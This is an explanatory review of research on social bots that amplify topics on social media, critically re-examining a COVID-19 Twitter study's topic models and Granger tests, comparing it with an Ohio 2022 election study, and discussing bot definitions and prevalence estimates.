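# Social bots that amplify selected topics: evidence on people, news media, bias and misinformation

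## What is a social bot, and what does it mean to amplify a topic?

A social bot is a social media account run wholly or mostly by software, often under the name and photograph of an invented person. Bots can post, repost, like, follow and reply at any hour and in large numbers. Their political use goes back at least to 2010. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) describes a small network of automated accounts that spread a smear campaign on Twitter (now X) that year, during a special election in Massachusetts. Researchers have since looked for bots in many large online debates. In some, including the debate about COVID-19, they found that bots gave certain topics more attention than people did, and that some news outlets later covered the same topics. It is harder to establish whether the bots influenced that coverage, and the answer depends partly on how one defines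 bots and amplification.

### From fixed scripts to language models

Scholars have not agreed on a definition of a social bot. Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, list eighteen academic definitions from 2016 to 2024. One from 2016 requires that the program try to imitate people and perhaps change their behavior, while another, from 2018, amounts to "malicious automated agents". Ng and Carley object that such wording makes misuse part of the definition. They define a bot as an automated account that creates, distributes or collects content, or forms and breaks relationships with other users. Grimme, Preuss and colleagues (2017), in *Social Bots*, use a broader definition that includes customer-service chatbots and phone assistants such as Siri. That is too broad for questions about public debate, because assistants like Siri don't post to people's feeds.

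The simplest social bots are scripted and follow fixed rules such as "repost everything this account publishes" or "repost anything containing this keyword". Most social bots worked roughly this way when Gorwa and Guilbeault surveyed them in 2018. They posted prepared messages or copied other users, and could not hold a conversation.

A cyborg account is one that a person and a program share. Nobody has settled how much automation this requires. Gorwa and Guilbeault ask whether the term covers someone who schedules posts with an ordinary publishing tool, or a broadcaster's account that posts headlines automatically and is occasionally checked by an editor. In the 2017 British general election, some people volunteered their profiles for automated campaigning, but owners don't always consent. The Social Science Research Council's *Automation*, a review of the field, describes attackers in Turkey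 who briefly took over real people's accounts and posted from them automatically without the owners or bot detectors noticing.

Language-model bots use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce new text on request, to write their posts. Early ones were fairly harmless. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) describes bots running the model GPT-2 that chatted with one another in late 2020 and early 2021, in Reddit forums created for that purpose. By July 2026 the same technique had become a spam problem. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* reported that X removed 42,000 accounts in a sweep against those using chatbots to post replies. Some spammers were using Grok, the chatbot built into X.

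Security and hosting companies have estimated that bots produce more than half of all web traffic. This well-known figure still appears in work on social media, and Ng (2026) cites it on the opening page of *The Foundations of Cyber Social Agents*. Gorwa and Guilbeault traced such numbers to crawlers and scrapers, which are a different sort of bot. They download and index web pages for search engines and similar uses, and do not post anything.

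### Automation, deception and coordination

Much of the confusion about bots comes from treating three properties as one. An account can be automated, deceive people about who is behind it, or coordinate with other accounts, and each of these sometimes occurs without the others.

Many bots are openly automated and useful. News organizations run accounts that post their latest headlines, and Ng and Carley's data included @CoronaUpdateBot, which posted public health information during the pandemic. Other bots gather requests for help after a disaster and pass on the locations. Sun and colleagues give the fullest picture of such bots. They collected the full histories of 3,389 Reddit accounts that users had identified as bots, and grouped the accounts by features such as posting rhythm, vocabulary and subject. They found eighteen types, including gaming, moderation and entertainment bots, though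 the types were not sharply separated (the clusters scored 0.245 on a measure of separation where 1 is the best possible). They excluded Reddit's own moderation bot, which had written more than 600 million comments and would have swamped the rest of the data. The sample underrepresents covert bots, because an account needed ten user votes to qualify and covert bots tend to disappear before they collect that many.

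Platforms differ on whether automation itself breaks their rules. Reddit allows accepted automated accounts and, from March 31, 2026, labels their profiles with an [App] tag, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. X is stricter. Social Media Today reported that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, told users that "if a human is not tapping on the screen", suspension was likely, even for people who were only experimenting.

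People can deceive others online without automated software. Researchers call a fake profile run by hand a sockpuppet. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll factory" outside St Petersburg, allegedly paid hundreds of bloggers to write under invented names, yet journalists have often called its output the work of "Russian bots". People can also coordinate without automated software or fake identities, as when fifty neighbors agree to complain about the same pothole at the same time under their own names.

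Some cases are hard to classify as bot or human. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which real, verified citizens publish messages that an AI system has written for them under central direction. No account is fake, so a rule that only separates bots from humans would miss it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a two-tier Iranian network in which "creator" personas, such as invented political scientists, wrote material that "amplifiers" spread. Software or hired staff could run such a network, and readers would see much the same thing.

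Coordination probably matters most of the three for amplification. Ng, using data from several platforms, concludes that bots' influence comes far more from synchronized activity than from what any single account does. If so, counting automated accounts is a poor way to measure the problem, because the count includes automated headline feeds but misses fifty people hired to type posts.

### Salience and agenda setting

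Salience is how much attention a topic gets compared with other topics. Agenda setting is the transfer of salience from one group to another, classically from the news to the public. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the effect in 1972, after a study of undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The issues these voters thought most important closely matched the issues the news had emphasized. (A match does not show who led whom, a difficulty that has followed this research ever since.)

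Later researchers distinguished three levels, and a made-up town shows the difference. Suppose its council proposes to raise bus fares.

At the first level, the topic itself passes from one group to another. If the local paper runs the fare rise on its front page all week, residents come to think of fares as one of the town's main issues, ahead of school places or street lighting, whether they are for or against the rise.

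The second level concerns which attributes of a topic the coverage emphasizes and the tone it takes. Coverage of the fare rise can focus on pensioners who will have to pay more or on buses that keep breaking down, and it can sound angry or resigned. Residents who read about the pensioners will tend to describe the fare rise as an issue of fairness, and those who read about the breakdowns will tend to describe it as one of maintenance.

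The third level is about links between topics. If stories on the fares regularly mention the new football stadium that the council is paying for, residents start to think of the two together and see the fare rise as a question of the council's priorities, even if nobody has claimed that the stadium caused it.

In the 2013 book *The Hybrid Media System*, the political scientist Andrew Chadwick described older and newer media as one system in which journalists, politicians and ordinary users constantly react to one another. The original theory had treated newspapers and broadcasters as separate from the public. Software is now part of this system too. In the town example, bots repost any message containing "fares", including complaints, until the word reaches a list of trending topics. A reporter sees the list and writes a story, a councillor responds to the story on X, residents argue with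 the councillor, and the bots repost the argument. The sequence could just as easily have started with the reporter. A keyword bot only reposts what someone has already written, but it may still amplify the topic.

Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-machine social systems* that, in mixed groups of people and machines generally, hidden bots can change what the group does even if no person behaves differently, because the bots themselves behave differently from people. People may also change how they act merely because they think machines are present.

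### Posting, reposting and replying

Topic amplification means raising a topic's salience, and a bot has three basic ways to do it.

A social bot can amplify a topic by publishing new posts about it. This also makes other topics less prominent, which is what some operators want. The Social Science Research Council's review cites a network of bots that in 2012 flooded Arabic-language hashtags about the Syrian civil war with unrelated posts. A large volume of posts can also influence what a platform's software promotes before it influences any reader. Turkish attacks that targeted Twitter's list of trending topics got their chosen keywords onto the list in 90 percent of cases.

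Reposting suited scripted bots because it shares somebody else's words and requires no writing. The post is still attributed to its original author. If three hundred bots share a resident's sincere complaint about the fares, it still looks sincere but seems much more popular.

A bot can reach a prominent account's audience by replying to its posts. For example, a bot with no followers can reply to the mayor's latest post and bring up the fares to people who opened the thread to read about something else. Scripted bots were bad at this because canned replies rarely fit the post they answer, but a language model can write replies that fit.

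### True posts in the wrong proportions

Bots can do harm by spreading misinformation, which is false or misleading content, whether or not the sender knows it is false. Even without posting anything false, they can produce a systematic bias, which is an error that leans in one direction and does not shrink with more data.

Suppose the people of the town write 1,000 posts about local affairs in a week, and 100 of them, or 10 percent, are about the fares. Bots then add 500 reposts of genuine complaints, so fares account for 600 of 1,500 posts, or 40 percent. Every complaint is true, but a councillor who scrolls through the feed to learn what the town cares about will overestimate fares' share of local concerns fourfold. Reading the feed for ten weeks won't correct this if the bots keep reposting at the same rate. A larger sample reduces chance error, but it will still show 40 percent, and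 the figure will seem more reliable.

Misinformation can also occur without distorting proportions, as when one resident wrongly announces that the night bus is ending. The two problems need different remedies, because a fact-checker can correct that rumor but has nothing to mark as false among the 500 reposts. Something similar to the reposts seems to have happened in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Research reviewed by the Social Science Research Council found that automated accounts amplified strongly partisan material, though not necessarily fake news.

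### How common bots are

*The Rise of Social Bots* (2014), an early survey, gave no total number of bots, explaining that nobody knew it and that estimates varied widely. In *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) estimated that bots made up 9 to 15 percent of active Twitter accounts.

The figures in recent publications come from very different sources. Ng and Carley ran a detector called BotHunter on about 200 million Twitter users in seven collections of posts about elections, films and the pandemic. Their paper is from 2025, but the posts date from roughly 2018 to 2021. *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026), a paper on the reliability of social media sentiment, cites the platform's own disclosures. WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) covers a company's analysis of the Georgia governor's race. Meta's *Report March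 2026* (2026) gives an estimate for Facebook, which Meta owns.

| Platform | What the share measures | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, seven events, about 2018–2021 | Accounts classed as bots, among accounts in the collection | About 20% on average, 43% for the US election | Ng and Carley |
| X, company disclosures | False or spam accounts, among daily users who count toward advertising | Under 5% | *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* |
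| X, Georgia governor's race, 2026 | Replies from accounts classed as inauthentic | Up to 25% in periods such as debate week | WSB-TV |
| Facebook, second half of 2025 | Fake accounts, relative to daily users worldwide | 4%, then 5% | Meta |

There seems to be no comparable public figure for TikTok, YouTube, Instagram or LinkedIn. Sun and colleagues found that the number of active bots on Reddit had been falling since 2022, but they counted only the bots they could identify, most of which were openly automated.

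These numbers disagree less than they appear to, because they measure different things. "Fake" is not "automated". Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts a personal profile that somebody made for a pet or a business as fake, and an honest headline bot would not belong in that category at all. The unit matters as well. Bots tend to post more than people, so their share of posts exceeds their share of accounts: in one collection of labeled accounts that *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* cites, bots were 43 percent of the accounts and wrote 52 percent of the posts. (That collection is no guide to how common bots are on X as a whole.)

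The number of bots in a sample also depends on its subject, because political arguments attract them. A sample from an election will contain more bots than a sample of everyone who logged in that day. Outside researchers see only public activity, whereas the platforms can see sign-in emails and internet addresses. Detectors also make mistakes. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) concludes that one popular detector's results are largely false positives, meaning people wrongly classed as bots.

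Counts of removed accounts are less useful than estimates of the bot share, though they sound more solid, because they don't measure what share of the remaining accounts are bots. X was suspending 208 bot accounts a minute in April 2026, or about 300,000 a day, according to Social Media Today. Reddit removes about 100,000 a day, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality*. On Facebook, removals rose from 692 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.1 billion in the fourth, while Meta's estimate of the share of accounts that are fake changed by only one percentage point.

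Even an exact count of bots would not show how much they amplify a particular topic. Moon (2026), in *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*, reported that X had found 200,000 inauthentic Chinese accounts, of which 200 were allegedly posting against AI data centers. Two hundred accounts could dominate a discussion of one county's planning hearing but would be a tiny share of the accounts discussing a presidential debate.

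## Which topics did bots push in the COVID-19 debate, and who followed whom?

*Algorithmic Agents in the Hybrid Media System* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured how much bots amplified topics early in the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States by comparing what bots, people and news outlets discussed over the same days. The study reported that bots gave more attention to political topics than people did, that bots tended to follow human conversation, and that partisan news outlets sometimes covered a topic the day after bots raised it. The finding about news outlets has the largest implications but the weakest statistical support.

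The data come from Twitter between March 1 and May 31, 2020, and mostly concern simple, scripted bots, which the researchers chose to study partly because software detects them more easily. Of the bots' posts, 75.4 percent were plain retweets, 4.8 percent were retweets with a comment, and 19.8 percent were original posts or replies. People also retweeted most of the time (69.4 percent), but they added a comment about twice as often as bots did.

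### Posts, stories and suspected bots

A commercial data vendor supplied 1,657,551 tweets that matched a list of 181 keywords and phrases about the pandemic. Duan and colleagues describe this as about 0.01 percent of all tweets on the subject. But the people in the collection averaged two posts each, which is far too many for a uniform random sample that small, so either the percentage is wrong or the vendor sampled some other way.

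The news sample consisted of 50,356 stories from Media Cloud, an open archive of online news. They came from six outlets: Fox News and Breitbart, classified as conservative; *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, classified as centrist; and MSNBC and HuffPost, classified as liberal. The Twitter data excluded 646 accounts that belonged to news organizations, because an outlet's posts about its own stories might otherwise have looked like a response from the public.

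To find the bots, they used version 4 of Botometer, which gives each account a bot score from 0 to 1. *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues, 2020) describes the program, which examines over a thousand features of an account, such as its posting rhythm, its vocabulary and the number of accounts it follows. Earlier versions treated all bots as one class, but version 4 has a separate classifier for each of several kinds, including spammers, fake followers and political bots, and uses the result from the most confident classifier. On labeled accounts from outside its training data, version 4 found 84 percent of the bots, and 64 percent of the accounts it flagged were bots. Most of those test collections held roughly as many bots as people or more. Where bots are rarer, a larger share of the flagged accounts will be false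 positives, because there are more people to misclassify.

Duan and colleagues therefore set the threshold at 0.7 instead of the more common 0.5, accepting that they would miss some bots. Of 711,205 accounts, 63,843 (8.98 percent) scored high enough. If Botometer still mistook 3 percent of the people for bots at this threshold, about 20,000 of the flagged accounts, nearly a third, would be false positives.

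They repeated the analysis with the threshold lowered from 0.7 to 0.5, and the key findings largely held. This was a mild test, because the change added only 11,517 accounts and kept every account above 0.7 in the bot group, including any people whom Botometer had confidently misjudged. Critics who think Botometer's results are largely false positives would expect the group to include many such people.

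Bots posted about three times as often as people, 5.85 tweets per account against 1.99. Their share of all the tweets follows from these averages:

- Bots: 63,843 accounts × 5.85 tweets ≈ 373,500 tweets
- People: 647,362 accounts × 1.99 tweets ≈ 1,288,300 tweets
- Bots' share: 373,500 ÷ 1,661,800 ≈ 22 percent

The total is within 0.3 percent of the true number of tweets, so the averages are accurate enough. Some very active accounts probably produced much of that 22 percent, since at least half of the bots posted at most twice.

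### Sorting tweets and stories into topics

The researchers sorted the 1.7 million documents by subject with a structural topic model, a statistical method that doesn't need a list of subjects drawn up in advance. It treats a topic as a set of words that tend to occur together, and each document as a mixture of topics. For a tweet that complains about empty shelves and closed schools, for example, it might estimate 60 percent Panic Shopping and 40 percent School Closures. The model is called "structural" because it also uses facts about each document. According to *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018), these facts can affect how much a document discusses a topic and how it does so. In this study, they were the date and the type of author (person, bot or one of the six outlets).

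Statistical checks pointed to between 40 and 60 topics, and Duan and colleagues chose 50. Four of them independently read each topic's leading words and sample documents and named it, then resolved their disagreements together. They discarded 17 topics as irrelevant, not in English or impossible to interpret. Of the remaining 33, 14 were political or societal, 11 were about public health, and 8 were about daily life.

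*A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic* (2026) describes topic modeling as a semi-automated process whose results reflect the researcher's choices. One such choice is what to count as a document. Nakka, Yalcin and colleagues (2025) tested its effect on one million tweets by US state legislators in *The study of short texts in digital politics*. Of 120 topics, 24 referred to a particular state when they treated each tweet as a document, and 43 did when they joined each legislator's tweets into one document. The COVID-19 model mixed single tweets with news stories many times longer, so pooling the tweets by author or by day might well have produced different topics.

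A tweet also contains very few words, so the model's estimate for a tweet depends more on its date and author type than the estimate for a news story does.

### What bots talked about more than people did

The bots talked about politics more than people did. Duan and colleagues name nine political or societal topics that took up a larger average share of bots' tweets than of people's:

| Topic | Extra share among bots, in percentage points |
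|---|---|
| Blaming China | 2.2 |
| Trump Response Failure | 0.9 |
| Relief Bills | 0.9 |
| Voting & Election | 0.8 |
| Critiques of Media & Misinformation | 0.7 |
| Hydroxychloroquine Misinformation | 0.5 |
| Protest & Arrest | 0.4 |
| Senators Stock Scandal | 0.3 |
| Economy & Market | 0.2 |

Apart from the topic Blaming China, the differences are small. All of them are statistically significant under a strict test, but with more than a million tweets, even a gap of a fifth of a percentage point will be significant.

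Bots differed more from the news. They gave more space than any of the six outlets to Blaming China, vaccines and the scandal over senators' share dealings, with gaps of 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points. They gave more space than the centrist outlets to 20 of the 33 topics, more than both conservative outlets to 17, but more than both liberal outlets to only 7. The low number for liberal outlets does not mean that bots resembled liberal media, because a topic counted only if bots discussed it more than both MSNBC and HuffPost, which differed from each other on several topics, such as masks.

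These comparisons use averages over three months, so the researchers needed a daily record for each topic to see whether one group's attention shifted before another's.

### From topic shares to daily forecasts

For every topic they built five series, one each for bots, people, conservative outlets, centrist outlets and liberal outlets. Each series has 92 daily values. To get a value, they combined the topic's shares in everything that the group published that day, then rescaled the result:

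$$x_t = \frac{s_t - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the group's combined figure for day $t$, and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are its lowest and highest figures over the period. If the bots' figure for a topic ranged from 20 to 120, a day with a figure of 70 would score (70 − 20) ÷ (120 − 20) = 0.5.

The rescaling puts a million tweets and a few thousand stories on the same scale from 0 to 1, but it hides absolute size. A rise from 0.2 to 0.4 for liberal outlets could mean two more stories or twenty. Because the formula only shifts and stretches each series, it has no effect on the significance tests that follow, and it cannot correct for days when everyone posts more. The researchers say they "aggregated" the shares, which suggests a sum, and a sum would rise on those days for almost every topic. If so, the series partly measure the total volume of talk, whereas salience depends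 on a topic's share of it.

They then fitted a vector autoregression to each topic. This type of model forecasts several series together, each from the recent past of all of them, and OTexts' *Vector autoregressions*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, sets out its general form. With five series and a one-day lag, the equation for liberal outlets is:

$$L_t = c + a_1 B_{t-1} + a_2 H_{t-1} + a_3 R_{t-1} + a_4 M_{t-1} + a_5 L_{t-1} + e_t$$

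$L_t$ is the attention that liberal outlets pay to the topic today. $B_{t-1}$, $H_{t-1}$, $R_{t-1}$, $M_{t-1}$ and $L_{t-1}$ are yesterday's attention from bots, humans, conservative outlets, centrist outlets and liberal outlets. The constant $c$ sets a baseline, the coefficients $a_1$ to $a_5$ weight yesterday's values, and $e_t$ is the forecast error. Four more equations of the same form, with their own coefficients, forecast the attention of the other four groups.

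That makes 30 coefficients per topic, which is manageable with 92 days of data. A three-day lag would need 80, and by the rule in OTexts an eleven-day lag would need 280. Duan and colleagues compared lags of one to eleven days with a criterion that rewards accuracy and penalizes extra coefficients, then used a one-day lag for all 33 topics. They also replaced series that drifted over time with their day-to-day changes, because two unrelated series with similar drifts can appear to forecast each other.

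A Granger test on this model checks whether one group's past improves the forecast of another. The economist Clive Granger defined causality in 1969 as this kind of improvement in forecasting, and Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Vector autoregressive models* shows that the test checks whether certain coefficients are zero. For bots and liberal outlets the coefficient is $a_1$. If it is zero, knowing what bots did yesterday does not improve the forecast for liberal outlets once the equation includes what the other groups did yesterday. The test produces a chi-squared statistic. With a single coefficient to test, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level, meaning that chance alone would produce a value that large less than one time in twenty.

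The last tool is the impulse response, which traces how a sudden jump in one series affects all the series over time. Suppose that, on some topic, people's activity each day is 0.6 times its level the day before, and bots' activity is 0.5 times its own level the day before plus 0.3 times people's. If people's activity jumps by 1 on Monday, bots' activity is 0.3 above normal on Tuesday, 0.33 on Wednesday (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6), 0.27 on Thursday and 0.20 on Friday. The effect lasts much longer than the one-day lag because each day's activity feeds into the next.

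### One topic worked through

Duan and colleagues use Panic Shopping as their example. Here are its eight Granger tests, with the probability of so large a value by chance (the p-value) in brackets:

| Group | Group's past as a predictor of bots | Bots' past as a predictor of the group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10.29 (0.001) | 0.18 (0.673) |
| Conservative outlets | 0.01 (0.929) | 1.03 (0.311) |
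| Centrist outlets | 0.85 (0.358) | 3.37 (0.067) |
| Liberal outlets | 2.10 (0.147) | 0.01 (0.911) |

Only one value exceeds 3.84, the one for people's discussion of panic shopping predicting bots'. Bots talked more about the topic after people did, but bots' activity did not improve the forecast of people's. In the impulse response, bots reacted the next day and the effect took more than ten days to fade. This is roughly what one would expect of accounts that mostly repost.

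The bots might also have helped to forecast centrist coverage, since 3.37 is only slightly below the threshold. Results just above or below the threshold are weak evidence either way, which matters for the totals.

### Who followed whom

Bots followed people on ten of the 33 topics. Five concerned daily life: Panic Shopping, School Closures & Changes, Critique of Wishful Thinking, Hope & Faith, and National Sports Cancellation. The others were Travel Bans & Global Lockdown, Economy & Market, Call for Mitigation Strategies, Testing Availability, and COVID-19 Research. The effects lasted three to ten days.

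Bots did not follow partisan outlets on any topic. They covered four topics less the day after centrist outlets covered them more: sports cancellations, travel bans, the economy and the dismissal of Captain Brett Crozier, a US Navy commander who had appealed for help with an outbreak on his ship. Duan and colleagues suggest that bots avoid topics that already get widespread attention. Bots may also react to news faster and drop it sooner. If bots and newspapers both cover an event on Monday, and only the newspapers still cover it on Tuesday, the model will show the same negative link.

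People did not follow bots. On three topics, people posted less after bots had posted more, and the researchers infer that people may have moved on to other issues.

Liberal outlets followed bots on six topics: Dog Immunity, Symptom Experience, Food & Cooking, Testing Availability, Trump Response Failure and the Crozier dismissal. Conservative outlets followed them on two: Racism & Xenophobia, and Masking & Personal Hygiene. Centrist outlets followed them on none.

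Duan and colleagues think outlets took up the topics that suited their politics. This fits MSNBC's coverage of Trump's handling of the pandemic. But Food & Cooking has no obvious politics, and coverage of racism and masks would have suited the liberal outlets at least as well as Fox News and Breitbart. The researchers also came up with this explanation after seeing the pattern, when they could have explained almost any set of topics as partisan.

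The results also fit poorly with the idea that bots passed their own priorities on to the press. Of the nine political topics that bots most clearly pushed harder than people did, news outlets followed bots on only one, Trump Response Failure. No outlet group followed them on Blaming China, the topic bots favored most.

There is also little sign that bots carried topics from the public to the news, although the researchers propose that bots may be "conduits" of this kind. Bots would have to follow people on a topic, and an outlet would then have to follow the bots. Both happened on only one of the 33 topics, Testing Availability. Bots followed people on ten topics and outlets followed bots on eight, so two or three topics would have overlapped by chance if the two sets were unrelated.

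### How many links would chance produce?

Each topic had eight tests, four with bots as the follower and four with bots as the leader, for 264 tests in all. At the 5 percent level, about 13 would be significant even if no group's activity helped forecast any other's. The published results contain 25 significant tests. The article mentions no correction for multiple testing, though similar work sometimes includes one, as in *Triggered* (2026), an analysis of how news coverage relates to activity in online communities.

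The excess over 13 is uneven. Chance alone would produce 1.65 significant topics per direction:

| Direction | Significant topics, out of 33 | Probability of at least this many by chance |
|---|---|---|
| People, then bots | 10 | About 1 in 300,000 |
| Centrist outlets, then bots | 4 (all negative) | 8% |
| Conservative outlets, then bots | 0 | – |
| Liberal outlets, then bots | 0 | – |
| Bots, then people | 3 (all negative) | 23% |
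| Bots, then conservative outlets | 2 | 50% |
| Bots, then centrist outlets | 0 | – |
| Bots, then liberal outlets | 6 | 0.5% |

The probabilities are calculated as if the 33 tests were independent, but they are not. A document's topic shares must add up to 100 percent, so when one topic's share rises, others fall, and significant results can occur in clusters.

This objection does not affect the finding that bots followed people. But the result for conservative media and the results for the three topics on which people seemed to turn away from bots are what one would expect if bots had no influence. There is therefore little basis for saying that bots put people off a topic, or that Fox News and Breitbart responded to them.

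The liberal result is harder to judge. Six topics is more than chance would usually produce in any one direction, but the probability that at least one of the eight directions would reach six by chance is about 4 percent, and any dependence between topics would probably raise it. No single liberal topic is significant after correcting for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent level by that number, which gives a threshold of about 0.0002. The strongest liberal topic, the Crozier dismissal, has a p-value of about 0.002 (chi-squared 9.71). Only two results pass the threshold, and in both, bots followed people, once on sports cancellations and once on travel bans.

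Many statisticians consider that correction too strict. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and aims to limit false findings to about 5 percent of the results it retains. Applied separately to each direction, it retains six of the ten topics on which bots followed people, one of the four on which bots moved away from centrist coverage, and none on which news outlets followed bots.

Taken together, the evidence from the six topics suggests that liberal outlets tended to move after bots, but it does not show this for any particular topic.

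### Breaking events and the one-day lag

Even if chance cannot explain a link between two series, one may not influence the other. The most obvious alternative is a common cause. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* lists hidden common causes among several ways in which Granger tests go wrong. *Advances in causal discovery methods for ecological time series* explains that if a hidden cause reaches two series at different times, the test will tend to show the earlier one leading the later one.

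Bots can repost breaking news within minutes, whereas a reporter's analysis may not appear until the next morning. After the navy dismissed Crozier on April 2, 2020, for example, such a delay would make bots appear to lead liberal outlets in the daily data, even if no journalist at MSNBC or HuffPost had looked at Twitter.

The model should partly control for events that moved everybody on the same day, because it also includes the previous day's tweets by people and coverage by the other outlets. But if bots and people react to an event together, the model cannot easily separate their contributions. The article reports only the tests that involve bots, so readers cannot check whether people's tweets predicted liberal coverage just as well. If they did, reporters may have been following the public, or the same news as the public.

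The one-day lag is also a problem. Duan and colleagues chose daily data because news often runs on a 24-hour cycle. But *The Temporal Turn in Communication Research* (Wells, Shah and colleagues, 2019), which two of them had co-written, observes that news now comes out constantly and meets an immediate response. If a reporter picks up a topic from Twitter at noon and publishes at four, both events fall on the same day. The model puts same-day links like this into the error term, where the Granger tests cannot detect them. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) notes that combining data over time can also create false links.

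Daily data may hide short-lived effects, as hourly data from the start of the pandemic suggest. Zhao and Zhang (2023), in *Time Change in Agenda Setting*, analyzed 205,625 English-language tweets about the coronavirus from January 26 to February 1, 2020. They also used Botometer, and compared bots with ordinary users and with the media's Twitter accounts. After a jump in bot activity, the public's response peaked within one hour and ended after nine hours. The response to media accounts peaked at twelve hours and lasted about a day.

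Zhao and Zhang also found nearly the reverse of the daily pattern. The public followed bots, bots followed media accounts, and bots did not follow the public. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Zhao and Zhang used one early week and counted posts by media accounts instead of news stories. Their evidence for the links involving bots is also modest (p-values of about 0.03). But the order in which groups appear to move depends on how finely one measures time. News and Twitter also predicted each other at lags of up to 24 hours during the US presidential primaries, according to *Road to the White House* (2020).

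Another assumption is that the groups' relationships stayed the same throughout. Wells and colleagues warn that such models average over the whole period. Between March and May 2020 the United States went from its first lockdowns to its first reopenings, and bots and reporters may well have behaved differently in the first week than in the last.

### Six outlets, and what the authors claim

The three pairs of outlets leave out a lot of American news, including the wire agencies, local papers and the broadcast networks. If a wire story prompted both the bots and HuffPost, the model could not detect it because it includes no data on wire stories. The choice of pairs also affects the labels, as Duan and colleagues call *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* center-left in one place and centrist everywhere else.

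The outlets' series are also based on little text per topic. The six outlets published 50,356 stories on the pandemic over 92 days, or about 550 a day. If they published equally, each pair produced about 180 stories a day, which is fewer than four stories' worth of text for each of the 50 topics. One or two extra articles about dogs and the virus could have moved the liberal outlets' score sharply. Noise like this can hide real links between series and create false ones, another of the failures that *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* describes.

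The researchers acknowledge several of these limits. They write that the study is descriptive and that their models cannot determine causality, and they recommend including more outlets. They also note that Twitter regularly removed suspected bots, so tweets gathered later from an archive, as theirs were, will miss some of the accounts that matter most. Collecting tweets live would catch more of them. They describe their evidence of coordination among the bots as preliminary, and they leave it to future research to determine whether bots bias the way journalists read public opinion.

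The researchers draw a bolder conclusion, writing that the results suggest "news outlets relied on bot-driven metrics" when these matched their politics. The study contains no data on what any journalist saw, or on the counts of likes and retweets that a reporter might have noticed. An outlet that ignored Twitter but reacted to the same events a few hours later could have produced the same six topics.

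## Do studies of other debates find the same pattern?

Studies of other debates find the same pattern only in part. In Ohio's 2022 elections, bots again tended to follow people, and newspapers barely responded to bots. Two studies of Twitter by a team in Beijing found instead that the public followed the bots. Researchers who studied Brazil and the 2020 US election compared what the groups talked about but did not test which group led. Where bots seem to have influenced anyone, they usually affected tone rather than topics, making what others wrote more negative.

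### Ohio's 2022 elections

*Social Bots as Agenda-Builders* (Arceneaux, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the COVID-19 study. It covers 935,021 tweets from May to November 2022 and examines agenda building, the stage before agenda setting, when campaigns, interest groups and journalists compete over which issues the public will hear about.

The researchers followed 32 accounts of campaigns for governor, the US Senate and the House of Representatives, and 47 accounts of Ohio newspapers. They found members of the public by searching for 24 election keywords and hashtags. They classed 2,064 accounts as bots because a program called Tweetbotornot scored them at 0.5 or higher. The Ohio broadcaster WHIO put the number of voters in the data at about 250,000, so bots were less than 1 percent of the accounts, compared with 9 percent in the COVID-19 data.

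The team chose 17 issues in advance rather than letting a statistical model find the topics. They identified the issues with 333 words and phrases and asked experts to check the lists. Using the same words for every group makes the groups easy to compare, but it misses any issue not on the list. They measured tone with LIWC-22, a program that counts words from fixed lists of positive and negative terms. They then used Granger tests to check which groups led and which followed on each issue.

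| Group that led | Group that followed | Issues, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Bots | 8 |
| Bots | Campaigns | 4 |
| Bots | Public | 1 |
| Bots | Newspapers | 1 |

These counts come from an apparently machine-written summary of the paper on media scholar Fabio Giglietto's website. The researchers' own statement, in University of Florida's *Social bots used in political campaigns can amplify messages and influence sentiment*, supports most of them. It describes the bots' overall impact as "moderate", strongest on the campaigns and with "noticeably weaker influence over the public and press". It names five issues on which bots led: civil liberties, energy, security, the environment and the election itself. The table has six cases of bots leading, which is consistent with five issues if bots led two groups on one of them. The statement does not mention the eight issues on which the public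 led bots, so that figure comes only from the summary.

If the researchers ran one test per issue at the usual 5 percent level, chance alone would produce about one significant issue in each direction. The probability of eight or more would then be less than one in a million, and of four or more about 1 percent. The public's lead over the bots is therefore solid, if the summary's count is right, and the bots' lead over the campaigns is probably more than luck. The public and the newspapers each followed bots on only one issue, which is about what chance would produce if bots had no influence on either.

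The bots had their largest effect on the tone of campaign messages. Both positive and negative sentiment in those messages followed the bots', and the effect was about twice as strong for negative sentiment. *Study* (Donaldson, 2026), a public-radio report, quotes Arceneaux as saying that the bots "elbowed the campaigns into talking about" some issues more than they may have wanted to.

As in the COVID-19 study, a common cause could produce the same result. For example, if a candidate releases an attack ad on Monday, bots may repost the angry reactions within minutes, while the rival campaign responds on Tuesday and Wednesday. Such sequences are common in election campaigns.

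Some of the finer claims are weaker. Republican campaigns followed bots on six issues and Democratic campaigns on three, a gap that could easily be chance. The researchers also write that bots transferred "networks", the links between issues, to the other groups (the third level of agenda setting). Their evidence is that all four groups tended to mention the same issues together in every month. But a match within the same month does not show who copied whom, and we would expect one among people arguing about the same election.

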